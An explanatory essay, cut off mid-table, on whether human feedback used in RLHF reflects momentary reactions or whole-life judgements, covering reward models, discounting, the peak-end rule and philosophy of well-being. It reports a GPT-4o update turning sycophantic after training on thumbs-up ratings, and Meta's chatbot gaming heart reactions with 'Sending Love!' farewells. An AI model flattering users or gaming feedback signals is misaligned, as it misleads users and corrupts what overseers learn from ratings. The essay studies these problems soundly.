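# Does human feedback for value learning reflect momentary reactions or judgements about a whole life?

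## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, and a programmer must supply the formula that scores its attempts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as the variant that learns from human feedback instead of a formula. RLHF suits tasks where nobody can write the formula but most people recognise a good result. It is one form of value learning, which means inferring what people want or value from their behaviour or feedback so that an AI system can act on it.

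People usually give feedback within seconds or minutes of seeing an output, but the output's effects can take far longer to show. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to leave a secure job, and likes its answer encouraging them to go. Their rating of that answer might well differ if they gave it at once, after a week, after a year or late in life. Developers mostly have the immediate rating. People do bring such questions to chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes users turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier.

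### From a comparison to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. First, contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train a language model to imitate them. Next, contractors compare several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a single score predicting how highly people would rate it. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the answers that score highly more likely. The reward model does the scoring in this last step, so no human needs to read the answers. A penalty stops the language model from drifting too far from where it was after the first step.

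To turn comparisons into numbers, developers need a preference model, that is, a rule for how a person chooses between two options. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes in this form:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Suppose a warm reply to the job question, urging the user to follow their ambition, scores 2.0, and a drier one that asks about savings scores 1.0. The difference is 1, so the rule gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, that raters will pick the warm reply. If the difference were 3, the probability would be about 95%. In training, developers instead start from the recorded choices and adjust the network until its scores make those choices as probable as possible.

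The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both leaves every prediction the same, so a score has no natural zero, and a high score does not mean that an answer was good. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, so both replies about the job could be bad advice. The formula also has no term for time. Whatever period the rater had in mind, the judgement becomes a single number for a single answer, and the same choice implies different things under rival preference models.

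### Reward, return and the discount factor

Time enters through the reinforcement learning. A reward is the number a system receives at one step. The return is the sum of rewards over a stretch of time, usually with later rewards scaled down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Gamma (γ) is the discount factor, which Lambert describes as a compounding multiplier between 0 and 1 on future rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. At γ = 0.99, it counts for about 90%. At γ = 0, only the present reward counts. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead still matter, at 1/(1−γ), which gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. *SP3O* (2026), which presents an algorithm for learning from comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, sets its horizon in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

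The designer, though, chooses what counts as a step, such as a frame of a video game, a word, or a turn in a conversation. A discount factor close to 1 therefore does not make a system take account of long-term effects on anyone's life. In the InstructGPT set-up, discounting hardly matters, because the episode ends once the system has received one prompt, written one answer, and received one score from the reward model, so there are no later rewards to discount. If the advice leads the user into a better career, or into debt, the training can take account of that only to the extent that a contractor guessed it while reading the answer.

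### Two-second clips and ranked answers

The modern method began with very short judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players using people's comparisons of pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs, spending an average of three to five seconds on each. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which members of the research team made in under an hour.

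The team asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. To predict a choice, they added up the estimated rewards within each clip and put the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. They did not discount rewards within a clip, which, as they note in a footnote, assumes that the rater doesn't care when things happen in it. That assumption is mild for a two-second clip but would be strong if raters were judging a whole career.

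The researchers chose the length of the clips to use raters' time efficiently. Longer clips taught the system more per clip but less per frame, while very short ones wasted time because raters needed a while to work out what was going on. So the researchers looked for the shortest clip at which rating time grew in proportion to length. This seems to have hurt the results in at least one game, Qbert, where the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of it were confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, and the system did better than a standard algorithm that learned from the game's own score. Those raters saw only a second or two of driving but seem to have judged where it was heading, so short clips don't necessarily lead to short-sighted judgements.

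Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors compare written answers to prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors also scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 7 and responded to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contained made-up information. Those who produced training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

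These contractors had not written the prompts, so they had to infer what the writer wanted. In one of the paper's illustrative prompts, the writer asks for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for a career. A contractor can tell which list is clearer or kinder, but can't know what the career is or whether the writer would be better off leaving it. The team ran into this limit early in the project, when they asked contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output, and replaced it with narrower questions, most of which a rater can answer from the text alone.

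### The signals in use now

Lambert reports that paid professionals produce the preference data for the most popular language models, and that a preference normally concerns only the last reply in a conversation. The shares of human and AI feedback used to train the newest models are not public. Some fields need no rater because a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, but no program can check an answer to the job question.

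The rest of the ratings come from users. Some products occasionally show users two replies side by side and ask which is better, and many put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. A company can use these ratings to compare versions of a model or to train one. During training, OpenAI scores each answer using several reward signals with different weights, which cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. In April 2025 it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model became noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users with agreement and praise that the facts did not warrant, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI thinks several changes, including the new signal, combined to cause this. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces a statement in which the company said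 it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Emoji reactions work much like thumbs. In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, which users give by pressing and holding on the message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Training the chatbot to earn hearts raised the rate by up to 28% in live tests, but when the researchers optimised heavily for hearts, the chatbot began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

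The farewells may result from where users place their hearts. Han and colleagues observe that users often give a heart to close a conversation on a warm note. Such a user may well be thanking the assistant for the whole exchange, but the data record the heart as a label on the final message. The reward model would then learn to score goodbyes highly. If so, training used a judgement about the whole conversation as a judgement about its last message.

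Other signals come from users' behaviour rather than explicit ratings. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Nie, Guan and colleagues built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and recorded whether users continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. They found such data noisy even after heavy filtering, and kept comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward. A user's next message can also be informative. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for only a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The method compares the probability the model assigns to its original answer with and without the complaint in its context, and uses the difference to train the model.

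The company behind the programming tool Cursor waits somewhat longer for feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company rewards its coding model partly on the edits it makes, and tracks whether those edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. This feedback arrives within an hour of the edit. As the model takes on longer tasks, they expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished result. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users, points to even later evidence, such as a returned purchase or a cancelled booking. It also recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result.

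### When, about what, and on what evidence

People who contrast a momentary reaction with a judgement about a whole life are usually contrasting several things at once. They may mean when someone makes the judgement, what period of time it covers, or what evidence the judge has. The signals above differ in all three respects.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it is about | What the person has seen by then |
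|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by a paid rater | During a labelling session | One reply against another | The conversation and the replies, but no consequences |
| Thumb or heart from a user | After a reply, often the last one | Formally one reply, possibly the whole chat | The chat, and their own circumstances |
| Continuing the chat | Within ten minutes, as Meta counted it | Unclear: the user may be pleased, curious or still without an answer | The latest reply |
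| Keeping a code edit | Within about an hour | The edit as part of a project | The code, and how it runs if they tried it |
| Returning a purchase | After a delay | The purchase | The item itself |

The table's columns can vary independently, so the table isn't a single scale from hasty to wise. Most nurses could answer "Are you glad you became a nurse?" in a couple of seconds, and the answer would cover decades, while an editor can spend a whole morning on one sentence. Judging later also doesn't always mean having more evidence. Someone who has read careful accounts of a hundred people who left similar jobs may know more on the day of the decision than another person knows a year after it, and a person who judges later may have forgotten a good deal. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this in its formal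 description of feedback, where every response depends on the state of the person giving it, including what they know and how exhausted they are.

The user with the secure job can make any of these judgements. An immediate thumbs-up is a momentary reaction, an evaluation given during or right after an event without further reflection or knowledge of consequences. But it can still be about a short or long period of the user's life. The user may press the button because the reply was kind, or because the advice fits the life they want to lead.

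By the end of a week they might have gone through their savings, talked to their family and thought it over. They could then make a considered judgement, one based on adequate information and reflection, before handing in their notice. If they only look back and give the conversation one overall mark, that is a retrospective rating, which depends on memory, in which some moments count more than others.

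A year later, the user can make a hindsight judgement because they have seen the outcome. They know what they now earn and whether they miss their colleagues, but they still do not know how the year would have gone if they had stayed.

Late in life, they can make a whole-life evaluation by asking how well their life has gone as a whole and what part the decision played in it. They could have attempted one on the first day too, but with most of the evidence missing. They could also still complain at eighty that the reply was too long.

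A thumbs-up goes into the training data as a 1 next to one reply. The record does not show whether the user was reacting in the moment or making a judgement about their life as a whole, so anyone who trains on it has to assume one or the other.

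## Momentary experience and the memory of it

A user's rating of a whole chat at the end depends on what they remember and how they weigh it. Psychologists have studied this kind of overall rating since the early 1990s, mostly for painful experiences. They ask people how they feel minute by minute, then ask them to rate the whole experience. The overall rating differs from the minute-by-minute reports in fairly predictable ways.

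### Moment, remembered and decision utility

Economists call the value of an outcome to a person its utility. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish several kinds of utility by how a researcher would measure them. Moment utility, which they call instant utility, is how good or bad an experience feels at one instant, as the person can report on the spot. Remembered utility is the person's overall evaluation of an episode, reported after it has ended. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, which researchers infer from what people choose. Most modern economists have worked with decision utility alone, partly on the grounds that rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them.

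Kahneman and his co-authors imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. An AI system that learned only from which toaster he used would infer that the shocks did not matter to him. Reward models also learn from choices, and a rater's choice can differ from the user's experience.

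People with ordinary memories have a milder form of the same problem. Pain makes someone pull a hand away at once, but whether they go back another day depends on how they remember the pain, so a distorted memory distorts that choice.

### When moments add up

Total utility is how good an episode was as a whole, worked out from its moments by some rule. Adding them up is the obvious rule. The economist Francis Edgeworth imagined in 1881 an instrument that would continuously record the height of someone's pleasure, so that the area under the curve gave their happiness over any period. Kahneman and colleagues prove what one has to accept for such a rule to be right. They need three conditions:

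- Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
- Making any moment better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total makes the whole episode better, whatever comes before or after.

Given some technical assumptions, these conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

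Here $u(t)$ is moment utility at time $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $v$ is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value 0. The function $v$ is needed because a reported pain of 8 need not be twice as bad as a 4. If one also accepts that raising moment utility in two episodes by the same amount for the same length of time never changes which episode is better, then $v$ is unnecessary and an episode's value is a plain sum of its moment utilities.

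The formula does not discount, so it resembles a return with γ = 1, and the order of the moments makes no difference to the result. Earlier moments can still affect how later ones feel. A strenuous walk, for example, is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk. Kahneman and colleagues account for this by counting the tiredness as part of how the walk feels. Moment utility therefore has to include the effects of everything that came before, which is a lot to capture in one number reported on a dial.

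Reward model scores fail at an earlier point, because they have no neutral zero. Suppose one chat has two replies that score 2 each and another has three that score 1 each. The totals are 4 and 3. Adding 3 to every score changes none of the reward model's predictions, but the totals become 10 and 12, so the second chat now has the higher total. Totals for chats of different lengths therefore can't be meaningfully compared until someone decides what counts as a neutral reply.

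### Cold water and colonoscopies

Pain does have a zero, which makes it easier to test whether people's overall evaluations behave like sums. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial added 30 seconds to this, during which the researchers secretly warmed the water by about one degree. Most students found these extra seconds less painful, but still painful. The students reported their discomfort throughout both trials on a dial from 0 to 14. The researchers had told them at the outset to expect three trials, and after the second, the students chose which of the first two to repeat.

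Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long trial, although it contained all the discomfort of the short one plus half a minute more. Of the 21 students who reported a clear drop in discomfort as the water warmed, 17 chose it, compared with 5 of the 11 who felt little or no drop. Seventeen of the 32 correctly said that the long trial lasted longer, but their answers had little to do with their choices. When the team repeated the experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so having to work the dial was not the cause.

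The researchers explain the result by two regularities. According to the peak-end rule, someone's overall evaluation of an episode is close to the average of its most intense moment and its last one. Duration neglect means that the length of the episode has little or no effect of its own. Suppose a patient reports pain every five minutes during two treatments:

| Pain ratings | Sum | Average of all ratings | Average of peak and end |
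|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 8, 8 | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| 2, 8, 8, 5 | 23 | 5.75 | 6.5 |

The second treatment includes all the pain of the first and adds more. It is worse on any scale where 5 counts as pain, because under the conditions above an extra painful stretch can never improve the total. But the peak-end average falls from 8 to 6.5, so a patient whose memory follows the peak-end rule would remember the second treatment as better and ask for it next time. The plain average also slightly favours the second treatment, which makes the experiments harder to interpret than they first appear.

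Patients show a similar pattern. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, studied 154 people having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having kidney stones broken up with shock waves. The patients' later judgements of total pain correlated with their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from a few minutes to over an hour, yet Kahneman and colleagues give a correlation of only 0.03 between duration and the overall rating, compared with 0.67 between the average of peak and end pain and that rating.

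Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether a less painful ending improves patients' memory of the procedure. In a randomised trial with 682 patients, doctors treated half of them normally. With the other half, they let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 out of 10, against 2.5) and afterwards rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4, against 4.9). Over about five years of follow-up, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and was statistically significant only after adjusting for the patients' medical histories, the reason for the examination and what the doctors had found. The trial is good evidence that a milder ending slightly improves the memory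 of the procedure, but weak evidence that it makes patients more likely to return.

It also raises a doubt about the peak-end rule. Average pain over the whole procedure predicted patients' ratings better (correlation 0.56) than the worst moment (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33) alone. As the table shows, a mild ending lowers the average as well as the last reading, so people who averaged their pain would also prefer the longer colonoscopy and the longer cold-water trial.

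There is strong evidence that people do not judge an experience by adding up its moments, but the evidence that peaks and endings have a special influence on memory is weaker than the fame of the peak-end rule suggests. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 effect sizes in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and retrospective evaluations, while duration had essentially no effect. The peak and end mattered more than the first or least intense part of an experience, but they predicted evaluations only about as well as the overall average did. Tully and Meyvis had already argued in *Questioning the end effect* (2016) that people do not inherently give endings extra weight. In research on well-being, Back (2025) found that peak and end effects depended on whether the question was global or more specific, and on whether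 a "peak" meant a moment, a day or a week.

### Ratings of searches and conversations

A rating at the end of a conversation is a retrospective rating of this kind. Suppose the user who is thinking of leaving a secure job talks to an assistant that keeps misreading their finances, and their irritation at its three replies is 2, 8 and 8. The conversation could end there, or the assistant could add a friendlier reply that is still wrong about the money but irritates them less, at 5. If users rate chats as patients rate colonoscopies, they will rate the longer chat better. A system trained on such ratings could learn to soften its endings without correcting its mistakes. The affectionate farewells that Meta's chatbot learned are a bit like such softened endings, though they may have had another cause.

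The closest evidence on whether users rate this way comes from studies of search engines and dialogue systems. In *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019), a laboratory study, people worked on complex search tasks, and their satisfaction with a session (a series of queries) correlated mostly with its last query. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which the formulas that best tracked users' satisfaction took this recency effect into account.

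In *Correlation Between System and User Metrics in a Session* (2016), Jiang and Allan compared relevance scores for each query's results with searchers' own ratings of how well they had done in the whole session. They used 80 sessions by 20 people, with an average of about five queries per session. The session rating had a correlation of 0.37 with the last query's score and 0.35 with the worst query's, compared with about 0.26 for the best and the first. These results would fit a peak-end rule with a negative peak, but the average score over all queries also had a correlation of 0.35, and with only 80 sessions the differences are too small to show whether a peak-end rule or an average fits better.

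The sum of the scores did not correlate with the session rating. It mostly reflected the number of queries, and people who had to keep searching thought they had done worse. Unlike in duration neglect, the extra length did affect how people judged the session, and it counted against it. Adding up the scores for each reply to get a conversation-level reward would risk rewarding an assistant for taking six replies to do the work of two.

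In dialogues, too, the ending seems to count for more. According to *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than what the system had done in earlier turns. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022) tried to predict ratings of whole conversations from ratings of single turns. Their 51 users put questions to people playing the part of a search system. After each conversation, the users rated every turn in order and then rated the whole. When the turn ratings came from outside annotators, the team's predictions improved if its models also represented how users continue or end a conversation.

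How soon people give the overall rating may matter too. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) cites older psychology experiments in which people gave extra weight to beginnings and endings, and endings counted for more when people judged without delay. On that evidence, a strong finish would raise ratings more if people rated a chat as it closed than if they answered a survey the next day.

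Giving the ending extra weight need not be a mistake, either. When someone searches for a tax rule, the last query often matters most because it found the rule, whereas a colonoscopy patient has no such reason to give the final minutes extra weight. Kahneman and colleagues caution that their experiments covered short episodes that people went through passively and that never mixed pleasant moments with unpleasant ones. A user steers a conversation and usually wants something from it, so a last reply that solves the problem may deserve more weight than three earlier replies that did not. The peak-end rule is therefore a concern for AI training mainly when a conversation ends pleasantly without solving the user's problem.

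Asking users to rate each reply separately would not isolate their momentary reactions. In the 2019 search study, people's satisfaction with one query depended partly on the other queries in the session. Users would also tire of being interrupted after every reply, so researchers often estimate their reactions instead. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) predicted 1,042 end-of-session ratings given by ten users of a voice assistant. Its model combined details of the last turn with averages over the session, including an average of estimated turn ratings. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), an AI judge predicts a score from 1 to 5 for a single reply, using the conversation so far, a profile of the user and a memory of their other sessions. These scores are guesses about momentary reactions, so researchers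 have to check them against something the user said or did.

Using outside raters does not solve the problem. When the doctors who performed the colonoscopies rated their patients' discomfort, they neglected duration much as the patients did. In an earlier experiment that Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues describe, people read lists of discomfort ratings that supposedly came from someone else. They judged 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8.

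Comparison seems to help more. When people saw a long and a short sequence together and were asked to choose, they almost always avoided the one with added discomfort, though most followed the peak-end rule when they judged sequences one at a time. This supports showing raters two complete conversations side by side, at least when one is clearly the same as the other with more trouble added. Side-by-side comparison would not help a user who has had only one conversation and is rating it from memory. For such cases, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, then estimating the total from the two answers.

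### Whether moments or memories should count

A developer who could measure both the moments and the memory accurately would still have to decide which one the system should serve. The cold-water researchers regard the choice of the long trial as a mistake. Every student pulled his hand out as soon as he could, and the team doubted that any of them would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds to stay in slowly warming water. The students picked the long trial because they disliked the memory of it less. Scientific American's *Colonoscopies Clarify Inner Workings of Minds* quotes Kahneman calling the confusion of experience with memory "a compelling cognitive illusion".

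*Back to Bentham?* builds a more general case on this. It argues that how good an episode was should not depend on when someone evaluates it, and a sum over moments meets this condition. Memory can also mislead people about more serious matters. Someone who neglects duration may look back fondly on short, intense pleasures surrounded by long stretches of mild misery, and Kahneman and colleagues suspect that this is why some addicts do not regret their addiction.

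They reject the argument that people should be free to choose because people generally know what is good for them, but they think the value of freedom and the danger of abused power are better reasons to leave people alone. They also apply the sum only where a separate value judgement has already established that pleasure and pain are what matter. It is plausible that pleasure and pain are what matter for most of a colonoscopy, but much less plausible for a career.

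One reply is that people have good reasons to care about their memories. A patient may remember half an hour in the clinic for years. Some would knowingly choose one more minute of mild discomfort if it left them with a better memory, and perhaps made them more likely to return for an examination that can catch cancer. Part of this reply is compatible with summing momentary experiences, since remembering also happens in moments. *Back to Bentham?* counts a safari in Kenya and the later evenings of slides and storytelling as one extended outcome, so a happy memory adds to the total each time someone recalls it.

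Meaning is harder to capture by summing moments. A nurse who studies for a further qualification after night shifts may enjoy very little of it and still be right to value it, partly because of what it leads to. *Back to Kahneman* helps explain the difficulty by giving two conditions that an episode must meet before its moments can be used to measure its value. The measurement must capture every relevant aspect of moment utility, and the episode must be fully independent of others with which it might be combined. The article argues that episodes that meet both conditions may be hard to find. Leaving a job is clearly not independent in this way, because how good it was to leave depends on what came next. Philosophers who think that the shape of a life matters make a related objection to summing.

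Kahneman later described the conflict as one between an experiencing self, which lives through the moments, and a remembering self, which keeps the story and makes the decisions. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) he gave up his earlier view that only the experiencing self's moments count towards well-being, because a theory of well-being cannot ignore what people want for themselves. The remembering self's neglect of duration still seemed to him a distortion, so he thought both selves had to count. This leaves open how much weight each should get.

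The computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses the two selves in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about building machines that serve human preferences. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he describes a request to fetch coffee as a "little local manifestation" of a much larger preference structure, about which the machine has only partial information. A machine designed to take this into account has a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off. Such a machine would treat a user's irritation at the third reply and their warm rating at the end as evidence about what they want, and would not take either as the goal. That seems better than maximising either one alone. But when the two conflict, the machine still needs some way to judge how each relates to the user's preferences, and the two selves disagree about that.

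A developer might look for something more basic than moments or memories, from which people's values develop. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (Butlin, 2021) asks whether human reward functions would be a good target. Butlin uses the term for a person's innate disposition to treat certain things, such as food, injury and some kinds of social contact, as good or bad for the purpose of learning. People then learn to value other things, such as ice cream, books or a particular friend. A reward function in this sense belongs to the person, unlike a reward model.

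Butlin judges a target by whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. Human reward functions might do fairly well on this test. If social contact is highly rewarding only within real friendships and families, a high-scoring life would contain them, and if progress in learning is itself rewarding, it would also contain knowledge and new abilities. But the brain generates its reward signals internally, so stimulating it directly might produce a perfect score. If reward is simply pleasure, a convincing simulation could also produce one. People may also have several learning systems with different reward functions, or none that the theory describes well.

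Butlin sets out these reasons but does not take a side. The brain stimulation case seems the most damaging, and it counts equally against using moment utility as the only target, because either measure could be very high in a life that many philosophers, and probably most users, would not consider good.

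## Judgements about a whole life

Someone could spend fifty years in constant pleasure from brain stimulation, and their family might still think the life had gone badly. That would be a whole-life evaluation. People make these evaluations about their own lives and other people's, whether or not the life is over. They judge how well the life goes for the person living it, not whether it is admirable or would make a good biography.

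Many philosophers deny that a good life is simply one whose good moments outweigh its bad ones. If they are right, adding up rewards can give the wrong value for a life even when every reward is accurate. Otherwise, a developer who could measure every moment would only have to add up the measurements, and a person's own judgement of their life would be a rough estimate of the total.

### A rising life and a declining one

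The best-known argument against adding comes from Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*. He describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and leads through early setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides through a disastrous midlife into a miserable old age. The argument runs roughly like this:

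1. How well off someone is at a moment depends only on the facts of that moment.
2. If a life's value were the sum of its momentary well-being, any two lives with the same total would be equally good.
3. The rising life and the declining life can have the same total, because each moment in one can match an equally good moment in the other.
4. It is reasonable to think that the rising life is better.
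5. So a life's value is not, in general, the sum of its momentary well-being.

Velleman argues that if people can reasonably believe the rising life is better, whether or not it is, that is enough to reject the view that a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments, because addition would rule the belief out from the start. This does not seem to be enough, because people can reasonably believe things that turn out to be impossible, as often happens in mathematics. Someone who believes in addition can therefore call the preference an understandable mistake.

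They could also say that people who prefer the rising life secretly imagine adult joys and miseries as more intense than childhood ones. Velleman doubts this, because he expects most people to explain their preference by saying that it is better for a life to improve than to get worse. He also finds it odd that, if a life's value were the sum of the value of its moments, every happy year of childhood would permanently raise the lowest value the life could end up with, since nobody reading the first chapters of a biography thinks that its subject is already "fifteen years to the good".

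The philosopher Michael Slote had earlier compared a politician who reaches high office after years without power with one who reaches it young and then loses it for good. Slote thought the first was more fortunate because goods count for more when they come late in life. Velleman disagrees about the reason. He suspects that a politician who could have a decade of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, would not care which. The politician would care if he learned that the later decade would complete a long rise and the earlier one would come before a decline.

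In Velleman's view, even an upward trend does not settle how good a life is. Suppose a politician's hard years could end either in winning office or in a lottery win and early retirement, and that both would leave him equally well off, moment by moment. Velleman thinks the life with the lottery win is worse, because office would have rewarded the struggle and the lottery makes it pointless. Similarly, ten unhappy years of marriage might lead to a happy marriage with the same person, or to a divorce and an equally happy marriage with someone else. Velleman thinks the life with the divorce has gone less well if the person regards the first marriage as a dead loss.

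Velleman argues that counting satisfied desires does not explain the difference. The person who divorced had once wanted the first marriage to work, so he changes the example so that, throughout the bad years, the person wanted just as strongly to start again with someone new. Each ending then satisfies one desire and frustrates the other, but Velleman still prefers the ending in which the person's efforts paid off.

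Velleman's most familiar example is learning from a misfortune. If only total well-being mattered, a person advised by a friend to learn from a tragedy could reply that they would rather learn something equally valuable from a book. Most people think this reply would miss the point. Velleman thinks the lesson gives the misfortune a place in the person's life, although it was just as bad at the time.

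These cases go further than the rising and declining lives because they imply that nobody could calculate a life's value even from a complete list of the values of its moments, in the right order. Two politicians could have identical lists, one because he won office and the other because he won the lottery, yet their lives could differ in value.

### Where the parts get their values

Velleman also offers an explanation of why the values of moments don't add up to the value of a life. A second egg roll is worth less to someone who already has one, so two are not worth twice as much as one. Moments also interact with earlier and later ones, but people leave this out when they judge how well off someone is at a particular moment. He compares this with judging someone's finances, health and emotional state separately. Those judgements cannot simply be added, since how much money benefits someone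 may depend on their health.

In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin argued against what he called the totting-up model, on which one calculates the value of a way of life by adding many small, short-term benefits. He thought that people have to compare ways of living as wholes. But as Velleman points out, Griffin still treated the value of a life as the sum of the values of its parts. He changed only the order, so that one first judges the whole life and then values each part by what it contributes.

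An engineer could do much the same by dividing a verdict on a life into rewards for individual steps. Velleman rejects this version too. People live through each moment as the present, and he thinks that what is good for them from that point of view really is good for them, not just a share of a final score. For example, a week of seasickness on the voyage of a lifetime is still a bad week, however much it adds to the voyage.

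On Velleman's view, each person has two sets of interests, one in being well off at particular moments and another in having a good life. He gives no formula for trading one against the other. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, similarly distinguishes how well off someone is at a time from the value of their life as a whole.

### Replies in defence of the sum

One defence of adding up the value of a life's moments is that later success makes earlier years better than they seemed. On this view, the politician's years without success were good because his efforts were going to succeed, while the same years before a lottery win were not. The philosopher Joel Feinberg similarly argued that death can make someone worse off before they die, because it ensures that desires they had then will go unfulfilled. John Bigelow, John Campbell and Robert Pargetter also accepted such retroactive effects,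 though they thought a life's value depended on the pattern of its moments and not on their sum.

Velleman finds it hard to believe that later events change the value of earlier moments. If someone grows up in poverty and later achieves everything they hoped for, people may say that adulthood made up for a bad childhood, but they don't say that the childhood was not so bad after all. That seems right about how people talk. This question matters less to a developer, because a report made at the time misses the effect of later events whether they change the value of the earlier moment or only the value of the whole life.

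A second defence is that stories matter through what they make people feel. A book chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, defends adding the good in a life and subtracting the bad, and counts narrative factors only when they affect experience. The successful politician may look back on the hard years with pride and the lottery winner with regret, and those feelings belong in the sum. Velleman's example rules out these feelings by stipulation, but it is hard to imagine the two men feeling exactly the same every day, and the example may persuade readers partly because they fail to do so.

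Hersch and Weltman (2022) defend a broader view, which they call well-being atomism, that the value of a life for the person living it depends solely on the value of each moment. An atomist has to say that the two politicians' lives are equally good or that their moments were not really equal. By contrast, Temkin (2009) argues in *Aggregation within lives* that objections to adding up benefits across different people sometimes also apply within one person's life. In *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, Dorsey (2015) finds the preference for upward slopes plausible but asks what best explains it before drawing conclusions about value.

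The preference for rising lives is therefore fairly weak evidence against addition, since hope, dread and memory could explain much of it. The lottery and marriage cases are stronger evidence because they hold the trend fixed. But they still depend on an intuition about people who feel the same as each other at every moment, and nobody has much practice judging such people.

### What an additive reward assumes

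The return that a reinforcement learning system maximises determines how it ranks the rising life against the declining one. Suppose that each life has four stages, and that the reward for each stage equals the person's well-being during it. The rising life scores 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the declining life scores 8, 6, 4 and 2.

| Discount factor | Rising life (2, 4, 6, 8) | Declining life (8, 6, 4, 2) |
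|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 16.29 | 18.10 |
| 1.1 | 24.31 | 22.10 |

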